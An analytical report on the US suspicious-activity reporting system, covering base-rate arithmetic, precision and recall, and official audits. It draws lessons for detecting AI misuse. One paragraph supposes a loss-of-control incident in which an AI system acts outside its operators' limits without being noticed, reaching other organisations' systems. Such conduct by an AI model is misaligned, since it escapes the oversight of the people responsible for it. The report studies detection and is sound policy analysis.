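# What Evidence on Public Suspicious-Activity Reporting Implies for Detecting Dangerous AI Misuse

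## Suspicious activity reports and the arithmetic of rare events

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a record of observed behaviour that someone thinks may indicate planned terrorism or other crime. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States built a national system around these reports. The reasoning was that people preparing an attack have to buy things, travel and look at targets in ordinary towns, where a neighbour or a patrol officer might notice. Governments and AI companies now face a related problem. Some people use AI systems to plan or carry out serious harm, such as violence, weapons development or major cyberattacks (dangerous AI misuse). An AI system can also act outside its operators' limits without them promptly noticing or stopping it (a loss-of-control incident). In both cases, the first person to see something odd may be a user, a supplier, a victim or a passer-by.

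Can many scattered observers find such cases without raising too many false alarms? The security record since 2001 is probably the largest body of experience with this kind of reporting, but it is frustrating to use because the agencies that gathered the reports seldom tracked how many led to an arrest.

### The path of one report

In July 2011 two US Marines were driving a government vehicle in Seattle when a motorist appeared to look at its licence plate and then tried to run them off the road. The Marines reported this to their commanding officer. The case appears in *Information Sharing* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

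Most reports begin with something more ordinary and go to the local police. Nextgov's *ODNI releases standards for suspicious-activity reporting* (2008) listed the nine steps of the original national standard, which start when a citizen or official reports something they saw. A police officer then gathers more facts, partly through interviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Information Sharing and the Nationwide Suspicious Activity Report Initiative* (2011) describes what happens next. The officer writes a SAR, superiors review it, and it goes to a fusion center, a state or local office that receives, analyses and shares threat information among police and federal agencies.

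At the fusion center, a trained analyst compares the report with a list of behaviours, such as an attempted break-in at a protected site or an expressed threat. The list comes from the Nationwide SAR Initiative, a programme begun in 2007 that standardises how agencies write, vet and share terrorism-related SARs. Roughly, the behaviour must reasonably indicate preparation for terrorism or another crime. Civil liberties groups helped tighten this threshold in 2009. If the report qualifies, the analyst enters it in a shared database such as the FBI's eGuardian, an unclassified system that feeds Guardian, the bureau's classified system for tracking threats. The report then goes to a Joint Terrorism Task Force, an FBI-led team that includes state and local police and officers from other federal agencies. The Marines' report reached both the Washington State Fusion Center and the Seattle task force.

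The FBI, which has jurisdiction over terrorism investigations, then decides whether to open an assessment, its lowest level of inquiry. In an assessment, agents can search public records, interview people and watch someone in public places. They need an authorised purpose but no particular factual basis. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) repeats an example from the bureau's internal manual, in which a marina owner reports that five Middle Eastern men have rented a boat for three days and asked for marine charts. That is not enough for an assessment, because nothing in it points to a crime or a threat. If the men also asked him to circle the military installations and nuclear power plants on the charts, an assessment may be appropriate.

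A supervisor reviews each assessment of this kind every 30 days and closes it, continues it or converts it into an investigation, in which agents may use undercover operations and polygraphs. GAO found that from 2018 through 2024, the FBI opened and later closed about 124,000 assessments of the type that starts from tips and leads, and converted about 14 percent of them into investigations. It closed 63 percent of the rest within 60 days. These figures cover all kinds of federal crimes and security threats, not just terrorism SARs. They also leave out tips that the FBI files as "information only" or drops before an assessment begins, so the share of raw tips that lead to an investigation must be lower than 14 percent, perhaps much lower.

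In Seattle, the bureau already had a related investigation open. It showed that the motorist had recently been in contact with a man facing charges over a foiled plot, the month before, to attack a military facility in the city. The motorist was arrested in September for assaulting the Marines. The Marines' report, taken alone, described frightening driving, and it became interesting when someone could compare it with information from an unrelated source.

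In practice, not all tips follow this route. Members of the public can bypass the police and send tips straight to the FBI's national intake centre. Mike Sena heads the association of the country's 80 fusion centers, which together have more than 3,200 staff and partners. In testimony filed alongside the *Written Statement of Joseph Mabin* (2026), he told a House committee that tips arrive through local agencies, federal partners, private firms, venue security and the public, and that no single reliable workflow brings them together. So triage, or deciding which reports to investigate and how soon, happens in several places at once, often on partial information.

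### What different observers can see

How much a report is worth depends heavily on where the reporter stands.

Strangers see conduct without its context. In May 2010, street vendors in Times Square noticed smoke coming from a car and alerted a police officer. There was little to interpret because the bombing was already under way. Earlier in a plot, a stranger sees much less. A Los Angeles police list of suspicious actions included using binoculars, taking pictures and drawing diagrams. The American Civil Liberties Union responded that most people do such things routinely. Patrol officers are also usually strangers to the people they watch, but they can stop a car and ask questions.

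Family, friends, classmates and colleagues can hear a person say what they intend to do, and they know whether it is out of character. ProPublica mentions a person trained by a violence-prevention group who helped stop a school shooting in California by reporting a gun in a fellow student's backpack. But few people are this close to any one suspect, and if they stay silent out of loyalty, fear or disbelief, there may be nobody else who can report the threat.

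A business sees a single transaction, but it knows what its other customers do. The marina owner's advantage is that he has rented boats to hundreds of people and can tell that a request to mark nuclear plants is strange. The same goes for a chemical supplier or a gun shop. US law turns this position into a duty for banks, casinos and some other financial firms, which must report suspicious transactions to the government. (Those reports share the name SAR and form a separate system. "Bank SAR" always means one of them here.)

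Messaging services, social networks and now AI developers also hold data on suspects. They may have months of a person's own words and can search every account at once, but they usually know little else about the person's life. A developer that reads a detailed description of a stabbing may not be able to tell whether the writer is planning a murder or writing a crime novel, though the writer's sister could tell immediately. Searching every account also means starting from a population in which almost nobody is dangerous.

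A person who misuses an AI system can leave traces with all of these observers, because that person has an intention, a household and a credit card. By contrast, a loss-of-control incident may have no suspect who confides in a friend or buys anything. The signs are more likely to be technical, such as unexpected network traffic, a credential used where it should not be, an unexplained computing bill or a changed setting. The people in a position to notice them are the operator's engineers, the security staff of whatever organisation the system has reached, and perhaps the firms that rent out the servers. Most of the public could mistake such an event for an ordinary software fault. However, computers can log nearly everything an AI system does, so an investigator who gets a good tip may be able to reconstruct the event far more completely than any human plot. Experience with SARs applies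 fairly directly to misuse, but for loss of control it is mainly useful for understanding what happens after a report comes in.

### Base rates, precision and recall

Any system of this kind must account for its base rate, the share of the people or events it observes that are truly dangerous. For terrorism in the United States, that share is tiny. *A Message from the Inspector General* (Horowitz, 2020), from the Justice Department's inspector general, cites an FBI count of 65 arrests of homegrown violent extremists from 2015 to 2018 for allegedly planning attacks. That is about 16 a year in a country of more than 300 million, or roughly one person in 20 million each year. The count includes only people the FBI found, so the true rate is higher, but even a rate ten times higher would be only one in two million.

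Two further quantities describe how well a reporting system copes. Precision is the share of reports that concern a real threat. Recall is the share of real threats that someone reports. A system can have excellent recall and terrible precision, and when the base rate is low it very often does. Reports about harmless people are false positives, and the false-positive rate is the share of all harmless people about whom the system produces one. Bayes' rule ties these together:

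precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of the whole population that is both dangerous and flagged. The denominator adds the share that is harmless but flagged anyway. When the base rate is tiny, 1 minus the base rate is almost 1, so the denominator depends mostly on the false-positive rate.

*An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, a piece on airline passenger screening by the digital rights group epicenter.works, describes a hypothetical city of one million people, 100 of them terrorists, and a detection system that is right 99 percent of the time. The system flags 99 of the terrorists and 9,999 other people, so a flagged person has only about a one percent chance of being a terrorist. People who hear "99 percent accurate" tend to assume instead that a flagged person is almost certainly guilty.

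In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI company has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious harm. An automated screen catches 90 percent of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everybody else. Few real classifiers would do as well on something as vague as intent. A second review then keeps 90 percent of the true flags and only 1 percent of the false ones. In the last row, the reviewer instead tends to make the same mistakes as the screen and lets half of the false flags through.

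| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | about 1 billion | 0.0001% | – |
| After the screen | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 90% |
| After an independent review | 810 | about 10,000 | 7.5% | 81% |
| After a review that shares many of the screen's errors | 810 | about 500,000 | 0.16% | 81% |

When dangerous users are rare, nearly all the gain in precision comes from flagging fewer harmless users. Catching all 1,000 dangerous users would raise the screen's precision only from 0.09 to 0.1 percent, while cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten would raise it to about 0.9 percent.

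The benefit of independent review depends on the assumption that the reviewer and the screen err on different people. Suppose the screen picks out violent language, and the reviewer judges the same excerpt in much the same way. Both will wrongly flag a novelist drafting a murder scene. The 1 percent figure might hold if the company tested the reviewer on harmless users in general, but he sees only the harmless users whom the screen has already flagged. If he flags all of them again, precision ends up slightly lower than after the screen alone, because he also clears a few dangerous users. Yet an investigator sees two apparently separate judgements agree, which looks like corroboration. Two tips from the public that trace back to the same rumour have the same defect.

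The odds start at about a million to one against any given user being dangerous. The screen is 900 times as likely to flag a dangerous user as a harmless one, and the independent review is 90 times as likely to keep a flag on a dangerous user as on a harmless one. Together they improve the odds by a factor of 81,000, which still leaves them at about twelve to one against. Separate evidence, such as a record of a telling purchase or a warning from a worried brother, might make up the difference. It did in Seattle, where a contact already on file did more for the Marines' report than a closer look at the driving could have done.

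Adding reviews also cannot raise recall, because reviewers never see the 100 dangerous users whom the screen missed and can only lose more of those it caught. Only a separate channel can recover the missing users. If friends and relatives report half of all dangerous users, regardless of what those users type, they will find 50 of the missing 100. If they notice only the ones who also type threats, they will find none of them. The best argument for distributed reporting is that it can recover users the screen missed, but this works only if the observers and the screen miss different people.

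How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged and on who has to check them. In *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2006) published a critique of mass surveillance by the National Security Agency that drew objections from his readers. The calculation on his page supposed 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people and a system that identifies 40 percent of them. One reader granted that three million false positives would be a problem, but thought that a system with 30,000 could be useful. With 400 true hits, precision would be about 0.013 percent in the first case and 1.3 percent in the second. The reader has a point, because a 1.3 percent chance might justify a two-minute check of existing records, though not a search of anyone's house.

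That second constraint is easy to underestimate. In the example, about 10,800 users remain after the independent review. The FBI opens fewer than 18,000 tip-driven assessments in an average year, across all federal crimes. If a single company referred all of its remaining users to the police, it would generate work equal to about 60 percent of that, although its billion users would live in many countries, so no one agency would receive all the referrals. Critics of the SAR system had the same worry early on. The Congressional Research Service noted that the FBI had documented around 108,000 possible threats, suspicious incidents and watchlist encounters in the 40 months to November 2007, and warned of an avalanche of irrelevant or duplicate data.

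### Why prevention is hard to measure

The illustrative example is tidy because it begins by stipulating how many users are dangerous. No real agency has that number.

Measuring precision requires knowing whether each report pointed to a real threat, and investigators often cannot find out. An agent who closes an assessment after finding nothing may have missed a real threat. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Efforts* (2020) acknowledged that some later attackers had been the subjects of closed assessments. A man who gives up his plan after two officers visit him will also look like a false positive in the files. Even when police arrest someone before an attack, nobody can be certain that he would have carried it out. The Seattle motorist was charged with assault, but nobody knows whether he would have gone on to do anything worse.

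Recall is even harder to measure, because it requires a count of the threats that nobody reported. Researchers learn of these threats if they end in an attack, but not if they fizzle out or have yet to be carried out. They can calculate the share of known plots that came to light through a tip, which is useful but probably overestimates recall.

The success stories that reach the public are also selected. Sena's testimony describes one from the days before the 2026 Super Bowl, when analysts at a fusion center in Sacramento found a man announcing online that he would fly a drone into the restricted airspace over the stadium. He already had a conviction for doing that at the same stadium in 2017. The analysts passed the lead on, and police seized the drone. The story is credible and shows that the chain can work under time pressure. But Sena chose it while asking Congress to support the network,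 and he didn't say how many leads his colleagues pursued that month without result. PM-ISE's *Nationwide SAR Initiative* page shows that the federal office that launched the initiative similarly counted it among its most significant accomplishments and supported the claim by describing better procedures.

Outsiders have long asked for a firmer measure of success. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service asked whether the number of SARs was a relevant measure at all. Two years later GAO found that the FBI counted the investigations that SARs prompted, but recorded arrests and convictions in a separate system that did not link them to the SARs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has made a similar complaint about the 2026 figures on assessments, which do not include convictions or plea deals.

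The newest attempt to evaluate SARs is a small study that NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, described in September 2025. NCITE plans to follow 75 to 100 reports from intake to outcome at several fusion centers. Its *Supporting Efficient and Effective Suspicious Activity Reporting* (2025) calls this "the most comprehensive evaluation of the SAR process to date". The researchers will try to predict whether a center judged a report unfounded, forwarded it or elevated it. The results should show a good deal about how analysts sort tips, but the sample is probably too small to show whether they sort them correctly. If one report in a hundred concerned a real threat, the whole sample would contain about one.

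## What official reviews found about the US reporting network

Before NCITE's study, federal evaluators tried to follow SARs from intake to outcome at twelve sites during the 2008–2009 pilot of the Nationwide SAR Initiative. GAO returned to the question in 2012, and a Senate subcommittee finished a two-year inquiry into fusion centers that same year. The three reviews seem to contradict one another, mostly because the reviewers counted different things.

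### The pilot of 2008 and 2009

From October 2008 to September 2009, twelve state and city agencies tried out the new procedures. They included the police departments of Los Angeles, Chicago and Boston and the state centers of Florida, New York and Virginia. According to the pilot's final report, *Information Sharing Environment (ISE)-Suspicious Activity Reporting (SAR) Evaluation Environment* (2010), a team visited each site to record how it already handled SARs. Trainers then taught analysts and officers the common list of behaviours, and technicians installed servers that let sites search one another's vetted reports. The evaluators used automated tools, interviews and surveys to find out how many SARs each site collected and shared, and how many investigations, arrests and convictions benefited.

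The schedule undermined much of this design. The team assessed Washington in November 2008 but Arizona only in late July 2009, ten weeks before the pilot ended. Sites could not share reports until they had an approved privacy policy, which took about six months. By the end, only four of the twelve sites were sharing data and searching regularly. PM-ISE's *Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting Initiative Status Report* (2010) acknowledged that this period was too short to measure the value of sharing. The usage figures were also doubtful, because test data looked the same as real data and had to be deleted by hand.

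Most sites could not say how many arrests or investigations their SARs had led to. Of the five that could report any figures, four gave a number of federal investigations and three gave a number of local ones, but only two could say how many investigations had ended in arrests or convictions. All five were big-city centers, where analysts work close to the detectives who follow up. In Washington, for example, four SARs led to the arrest of someone responsible for 25 bomb threats, although the threats themselves had already drawn some attention.

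The evaluators nevertheless concluded that "the SAR process produced operational impact". Only two of the twelve sites could report on arrests or convictions, so the evidence supports the weaker claim that some SARs helped some cases. The evaluators also had no comparison group, so they could not tell how many of those cases the detectives would have made under the old procedures.

The pilot's figures on screening are more informative.

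| Site | SARs | What the site kept or passed on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 5,727 | 12 judged potentially terrorism-related | 0.2% |
| Virginia | 347 | 7 judged potentially terrorism-related | 2% |
| An agency that PM-ISE did not name | over 2,100 | 167 referred to the FBI-led task force | 8% |

The last column ranges from 0.2 to 8 percent, even though the agencies used the same national standard. Part of the gap comes from counting different things, since referring a SAR to the task force is not quite the same as judging that it meets the standard. But most of Florida's SARs predated the pilot, while the unnamed agency's came from officers trained in what to look for. The share of useful reports seems to depend heavily on what people have been told to report.

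PM-ISE took the heavy screening as a sign that training was working, but admitted it had too little data to be sure. One site threw out almost 95 percent of its old reports. This would have saved investigators a lot of work, but the figure doesn't show whether analysts threw out the right reports.

The unnamed agency also opened 26 local terrorism cases and made 50 arrests for other crimes. Ordinary offenders vastly outnumber terrorists, so a system in which police record suspicious behaviour will mostly catch ordinary offenders, whatever its founders intended. PM-ISE recommended extending the process to all crimes. That may well be sensible policing, but it also makes the system harder to judge, because a center can point to drug and gang arrests when asked about terrorism.

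### GAO's audit of the national system

PM-ISE recommended expanding the initiative nationwide and, in the same document, developing a plan to measure its results. The Justice Department set up a program office in March 2010 to run the expansion. When GAO audited the initiative between February 2012 and March 2013, the expansion was nearly complete, but there was still no plan for measuring results.

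GAO analysed the program's documents and data and interviewed officials at seven of the 78 fusion centers, nearby FBI field offices, five local police agencies and two federal agencies. It chose the centers for variety and deliberately included four that had voiced concerns about the FBI's database, so its tallies describe only those offices, not the whole network. GAO did not sample SARs and trace what happened to each.

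Officials at six of the seven centers and four of the five police agencies GAO interviewed said the process generally worked well for them. Several thought the common standard had improved the quality of reports. By early 2013, 74 centers could share vetted SARs, and more than 14,200 local police agencies could send reports through them.

However, the reports did not always reach the FBI. A center could put a vetted SAR in eGuardian or in Shared Spaces, a set of servers that the centers controlled. Other centers could read the reports on a server but could not copy or change them. Some centers preferred Shared Spaces because their privacy policies required them to be able to delete a report, and anything they sent to eGuardian also went into the FBI's classified files. In November 2011, federal officials believed that more than 1,000 vetted SARs were in Shared Spaces but not in eGuardian.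 A year later, the FBI and the centers had accounted for 700 or 800 of them but could not confirm that the FBI had received the other 200 to 300.

The centers said they passed such reports on by telephone, email or fax. The FBI could also search Shared Spaces, but the search tool could not list reports by entry date, which made it hard to work out what was missing. Analysts may have approved reports that the agency with jurisdiction never saw.

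Contrary to what critics had expected, none of the FBI task force officials whom GAO interviewed for the 2013 audit thought the initiative had sent them too many irrelevant reports. GAO's 2007 review of fusion centers had found, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, that overlapping information systems overwhelmed users with duplicates. In 2013, officials from all seven task forces worried instead that the centers were withholding information. The list of behaviours that analysts used was narrower than the FBI's own criteria and left out, for instance, some information about terrorist financing. One center had given its local task force about 270 incident reports with possible links to terrorism over roughly 16 months. Only about 10 percent of them met the national standard, so the task force would not have received the rest if the center had shared only reports that met it.

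Tight screening trades recall for precision. It protects innocent people and saves investigators' time, but analysts withhold reports without seeing the FBI's classified files, and the FBI then can't compare those reports with the files. Three of the seven centers also did some investigating of their own before deciding whether to share a report, which FBI officials feared could disrupt ongoing cases.

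GAO also found that people who submitted reports seldom learned what happened to their reports, although executives at all seven centers said feedback on outcomes was important. After the FBI's initial assessment, eGuardian showed the submitter whether the bureau saw a possible link to terrorism that warranted an investigation, an inconclusive link or no link. But executives and analysts at four of the seven centers did not know about this feature, and two of the five police agencies had no eGuardian account. An officer who reports a man for photographing a bridge and hears nothing back cannot learn whether similar behavior is worth reporting. The lack of feedback can also affect the man, because a center that never hears that the FBI has cleared him may keep using the report in its analysis.

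Patrol officers' training was a 15-minute video, which many watched at roll call. The program office had aimed to train all of the roughly 800,000 US officers by the end of 2011 but had reached about 290,000 by February 2013. It surveyed fusion center analysts about their eight-hour course, which 94 percent rated good or excellent, but did not formally survey patrol officers. The survey ratings do not show whether a trained person can tell a suspicious report from a harmless one. Officers whom GAO interviewed suggested adding a quiz.

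### From reports to investigations

GAO reported that the number of vetted SARs available on the network rose from 3,256 in January 2010 to 27,855 in October 2012. It described this as an increase of more than 750 percent, which is a little misleading because these are running totals that rise whenever centers add more reports than they delete. The growth was also very uneven. The network gained about 5,700 reports between April and July 2011 but only about 750 between January and April 2012. Some of the jumps probably came from newly connected centers loading their backlogs. The growth therefore shows that reports were accumulating on the network, but it is weak evidence that people were noticing more suspicious activity.

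The FBI opened 295 investigations on the basis of these reports in fiscal year 2010, 475 in 2011 and 517 in 2012, with the last count ending three weeks before the fiscal year did. That makes 1,287. Dividing by the 27,855 reports then available gives

1,287 / 27,855 ≈ 4.6 percent,

or about one investigation for every 22 vetted reports. The ratio is rough. Counting only the reports added in each year, it comes to about 3.7 percent for 2011 and 6.4 percent for 2012.

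Precision among vetted reports is probably lower than 4.6 percent, because that figure counts investigations opened, and many investigations find nothing. Opening one means only that an agent thought the matter deserved a closer look. GAO's figures do not establish a minimum for precision, because the FBI did not connect SARs with arrests or convictions.

The denominator also leaves out the reports that analysts rejected earlier. If centers nationwide had screened reports as Virginia did in the pilot, there would have been about one FBI investigation for every 1,100 raw reports. At Florida's rate, there would have been one for every 10,000. Neither site is typical, so these figures are only illustrations, but they suggest how much screening each investigation requires.

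In other ways, the ratio understates the reports' value. It counts investigations that SARs started and probably misses SARs that strengthened investigations already open, as the Marines' report did in Seattle. FBI officials told GAO that a report that leads nowhere by itself can still help reveal a pattern. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which helps fund the centers and writes its own analyses from SARs, tried to measure this value. It examined 3,044 reports from 2007 to 2011 and judged 69 percent of them useful or potentially useful. Reports passed if they met the standard's criteria and included enough detail, such as a name or an address, so a complete report about a harmless tourist would have qualified.

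GAO wanted the program office to measure arrests, convictions and thwarted threats. It acknowledged that such measures are hard to devise, but pointed out that US Customs and Border Protection had developed some for its method of choosing which cargo to inspect. The comparison is perhaps not quite fair, because an agent who interviews a suspicious man may never find out whether the suspicion was right. An inspector who opens a flagged container finds out within hours, and can open a few unflagged ones to see what the system misses.

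The Justice Department accepted all five of GAO's recommendations, and GAO later closed four as implemented. In January 2014 the initiative made eGuardian its only platform, so reports no longer got stuck in the other system and users had access to the FBI's feedback. The program office also began surveying officers about their training. GAO closed the fifth recommendation, to measure results, as not implemented. The FBI and DHS had produced an improved monthly report in 2014, but it did not measure what difference SARs made. In August 2017 FBI officials said that linking SARs to outcomes would require examining cases by hand across several computer systems, and that building an electronic link was not a priority.

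This excuse is weaker than it sounds, because with around 500 investigations a year, a decent estimate doesn't require an electronic link. A few analysts with the right clearances could draw 200 investigations at random, wait until most had closed, and read the files. This would give the first national estimate of how often a SAR-based investigation found anything, though it would not show how many threats went unreported.

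### The Senate inquiry into fusion centers

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its findings in October 2012, five months before GAO did. Carl Levin, a Democrat, and Tom Coburn, the Republican who had started the inquiry, both signed them. Their staff took a more direct approach than the other reviewers by reading the reports.

DHS posted its own officers to fusion centers, where they turned local information into raw intelligence reports for federal agencies. The investigators reviewed all 610 drafts of these reports from April 2009 through April 2010. These were not SARs, which analysts share through a separate channel, so the inquiry tested a related system rather than the one GAO audited.

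DHS never published 188 of the 610 drafts. Its reviewers cancelled about 30 percent of drafts overall but more than 45 percent of those about terrorism, according to emptywheel's *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer* (2012), a blog post with long extracts from the inquiry. A high rejection rate can mean that quality control is working, but the higher rate for terrorism drafts reflects poorly on a network founded for counterterrorism. Reviewers may have held these drafts to a stricter standard, partly because some described lawful speech and reading.

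The investigators found no report from the 13 months that had uncovered a terrorist threat, and no case of a fusion center helping to disrupt an active plot. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized*, one of the errors they described was a 2011 report by the Illinois center that a hacker in Russia had used stolen passwords to break into a water district's control system. The supposed hacker was a utility employee who had logged in legitimately while on a family holiday. The log accurately recorded an unusual login, but the analysts explained it wrongly, and the employee could have corrected them.

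DHS could not tell the investigators what the centers had cost, and its estimates of federal spending on them ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. The SAR initiative was cheap by comparison. PM-ISE and the program office together spent about $18 million on it from fiscal year 2006 through 2012, according to GAO. That figure excludes the time of federal staff, police and analysts, and paying people to read the reports is the expensive part of distributed reporting.

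Thirteen months without a disrupted plot is strong evidence against a network that regularly breaks up plots through this channel, but weak evidence against one that does so every year or two, because plots are rare enough for chance to matter. If the centers had helped to stop one plot a year on average, and such successes came at random, the chance of seeing none in 13 months would be about one in three. At three a year, it would be about 4 percent.

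Coburn's claims went well beyond his evidence. He said that fusion centers had not produced one piece of actionable intelligence in nine years and had probably cost more than $1.4 billion, as Johnson (2012) reported for NPR. His staff had reviewed only 13 months of that period, and $1.4 billion was the top of DHS's range of cost estimates.

### The replies

DHS called the inquiry fundamentally flawed and its results "out of date, inaccurate and misleading". The investigators had worked from copies edited to protect classified information, which officials said limited their ability to judge how useful the intelligence was. According to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*, the department also complained that the inquiry looked too narrowly at the information the program produced and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence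 officials.

Joe Lieberman, who chaired the full committee, rejected the subcommittee's central claim within hours. Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel's criticisms* (2012) reported his statement that the public record showed fusion centers playing a significant role in many recent terrorism cases, and that they had helped generate hundreds of tips and leads behind FBI investigations then under way. He also argued, according to The Washington Times (2012), that the investigators had not accounted for the centers' recent progress. An official at the National Governors Association likewise told Maggie Clark, writing for Governing, that the information was old.

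Susan Collins, the senior Republican on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, was gentler. In the committee's *Senator Collins’ Statement on Fusion Centers Report*, she called the inquiry an important contribution and agreed that the centers needed clearer budgets, better performance measures and properly trained analysts. But she also cited repeated expert testimony about their unique value, since state and local responders are likely to be the first to see suspicious activity. Peter King, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, sided with her and Lieberman in that committee's *Chairman King Statement on Fusion Center Report from Senate Subcommittee*.

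The complaint that the Senate subcommittee used old information has merit. Its review period ended in April 2010, when the SAR network held 3,723 vetted reports and the program office had existed for only a few weeks. By the time the subcommittee published, the network held more than seven times as many.

GAO's figures also support Lieberman's claim about hundreds of leads, since the FBI had opened 1,287 investigations from SARs by September 2012. But this does not refute the subcommittee, which was counting threats rather than investigations. Because plots are so rare, it would not be surprising if hundreds of investigations uncovered none. The FBI could have settled much of the argument by tracing how those investigations ended.

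The dispute over individual cases was about what would have happened without the fusion centers. DHS credited them in two famous cases, the attempted Times Square bombing of 2010 and the 2009 plot by Najibullah Zazi, who travelled from Colorado to New York intending to blow himself up on the subway. Janet Napolitano, then the homeland security secretary, said in a 2010 speech that a fusion center near Denver had played the key role in combining information from the public with the FBI's evidence against Zazi.

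The subcommittee found that the Colorado center had checked a few public databases and answered questions from the press. State troopers assigned to the center did crucial work on the case, but they were also assigned to help the FBI, and the investigators concluded that they would have done the same work without any center. The investigators also said that existing channels would have carried the information in the Times Square case anyway.

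The subcommittee seems to be right about the facts of the Zazi case, and Napolitano's claim looks inflated. The subcommittee's view of what would have happened without the fusion center is less secure. PM-ISE had concluded from the pilot that sharing worked best when local and federal staff sat together or close by, and that new technology did not replace personal relationships. If so, troopers who belong to a fusion center and also work with the FBI are close to what the centers were meant to provide. A review of written reports would miss what these staff shared in conversation, but neither side could show how often such conversations mattered.

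Michael Downing, who ran counterterrorism for the Los Angeles police, told the Los Angeles Times, "There’s a lot of white noise, but there are occasionally gold nuggets." The regional center had more than 80 full-time staff and drew information from 166 police departments. Downing said that in the previous year it had helped start terrorism investigations by sharing two reports. One was about extremist literature seen in a car during a traffic stop. The other was about a man who walked into a youth meeting at an Islamic center and tried to recruit the young people there to kill unbelievers.

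The second report is much stronger because it describes a stated intention, comes from people who were in the room, and has few plausible innocent explanations. The literature in the first report could have belonged to a student, a journalist or a worried parent. Downing did not know whether either case had led to a conviction.

### The network since the reviews

The program office that GAO audited no longer exists as a separate body, and the FBI and DHS now jointly run the initiative. Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee reviewed the fusion centers in 2013 and began another review in the Congress that opened in 2017.

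The centers have also created a risk of data breaches, which none of the early reviewers measured. In 2020 hackers breached a contractor that worked for fusion centers and exposed hundreds of thousands of sensitive records from the FBI, DHS and other police agencies. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that has criticised the centers' structure and operations, cites the breach in arguing for tighter federal oversight. A false alarm can still harm an innocent person after an agent closes the file, because the person's name may stay in a database for up to five years under the retention rules that GAO described, and anyone who breaks into the database can read it.

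The Department of Justice's *Information Sharing Environment-Suspicious Activity Reporting (ISE-SAR) Functional Standard* (2023) updates the rules that analysts in the pilot used to decide what counts as a terrorism-related SAR. The network has grown slightly, from the 78 centers in GAO's audit to the 80 that Sena described to Congress in 2026. GAO's 2026 figures on FBI assessments do not separate SARs from other tips, so they cannot show whether the ratio of one investigation to 22 vetted reports has improved since 2012.

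## Who gets reported: bias, speech and the legal threshold

The FBI opened about one investigation for every 22 vetted SARs, so most of the people in those reports have probably done nothing wrong. Los Angeles has unusually detailed evidence on who gets reported. Its police began writing SARs in March 2008, and the Inspector General of the Police Commission, which oversees the department, has since read several years' worth.

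### The Los Angeles audits

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Suspicious Activity Reporting System Audit* (2013) covered all 78 SARs that the police processed from February to May 2012. Police analysts had approved 68 of them and sent them to the regional fusion center. Only 33 of the 68 named anyone, for a total of 39 people. The auditors agreed with all 78 of the analysts' decisions. Black people were the largest group in the auditors' chart of the 39 people by race, but the auditors did not compare the chart with any wider population.

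They also published a count of arrests, which federal agencies never managed to produce. In 2012 the department recorded 322 SARs and 19 arrests for associated crimes, or about one arrest for every 17 SARs. The arrests involved criminal threats, bomb threats and explosives. The police would probably have heard about many bomb threats without a SAR programme, so the figure does not show what the programme added.

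In the same month, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a grassroots group that wants the programme abolished, published a "People's Audit" of police surveillance, according to The Intercept's *L.A. Activists Want to Bring Surveillance Conversation Down to Earth* (2016). The Coalition wanted the audit to gather what little information was public and to reflect residents' views. The Coalition relies on the Inspector General's counts to argue that the programme is racially biased. It has had few alternatives, because police managers said that his auditors were the only outsiders who had examined the paper files.

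The Coalition sometimes overstates what these counts show. In *Why We're Demanding Public Hearings*, it treated all of the nearly 5,000 SARs filed from March 2008 to April 2012 as false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the arrests. It also said that over 82 percent of the SARs in the first audit's sample were about non-white people. That percentage matches 32 of the 39 named people, so it seems to count people of unknown race as non-white.

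The Coalition's complaint about the next audit is stronger. The Inspector General's *Review of Suspicious Activity Reports, Fiscal Year 2013/2014* (2015) covered 215 SARs. The police had sent 161 of them, which named 109 people, to the fusion center. KPCC reported in *Terrorism* that Alexander Bustamante, then the Inspector General, said he had found no evidence of racial profiling. In *LAPD Inspector General Absurdly Denies Evidence of Racial Profiling*, the Coalition replied that 30 percent of the people in the SARs sent to the center were Black, in a city where fewer than 10 percent of residents are.

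The Coalition's coordinator, Hamid Khan, told The Intercept that the police did not find this troubling because there were so few reports. But chance is a poor explanation, because if the 109 people had been drawn at random from the city's population, about 10 would have been Black, and the Coalition's percentage implies that about 33 were.

The Inspector General's *Review of Suspicious Activity Reports 2016* (2019) is the most useful of the audits because it lists, for each of 348 SARs from 2016 and 2017, the main person's recorded descent and what happened to the report.

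| Recorded descent | SARs | Approved by police | Accepted by fusion center | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" | 89 | 44 | 30 | 34% |
| White | 65 | 32 | 19 | 29% |
| Hispanic | 50 | 18 | 4 | 8% |
| Black | 35 | 19 | 9 | 26% |
| Asian, Middle Eastern, Persian or Afghan | 14 | 11 | 6 | 43% |
| Unknown | 95 | 48 | 27 | 28% |

Black people were the subjects of 35 of the 348 SARs, or 10 percent. The share rises to 14 percent if people of unknown race are left out. In its *Letter on Inspector General Audit of SAR Program* (2021), the Coalition also left out everyone recorded as "Other". That reduces the total to 164 and raises the Black share to about 21 percent (the letter gives 22), which the Coalition compared with the city's 9.4 percent. It is reasonable to leave out the unknowns if their race is missing more or less at random, but not the people recorded as "Other", because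 most of them had a known background that didn't fit the form.

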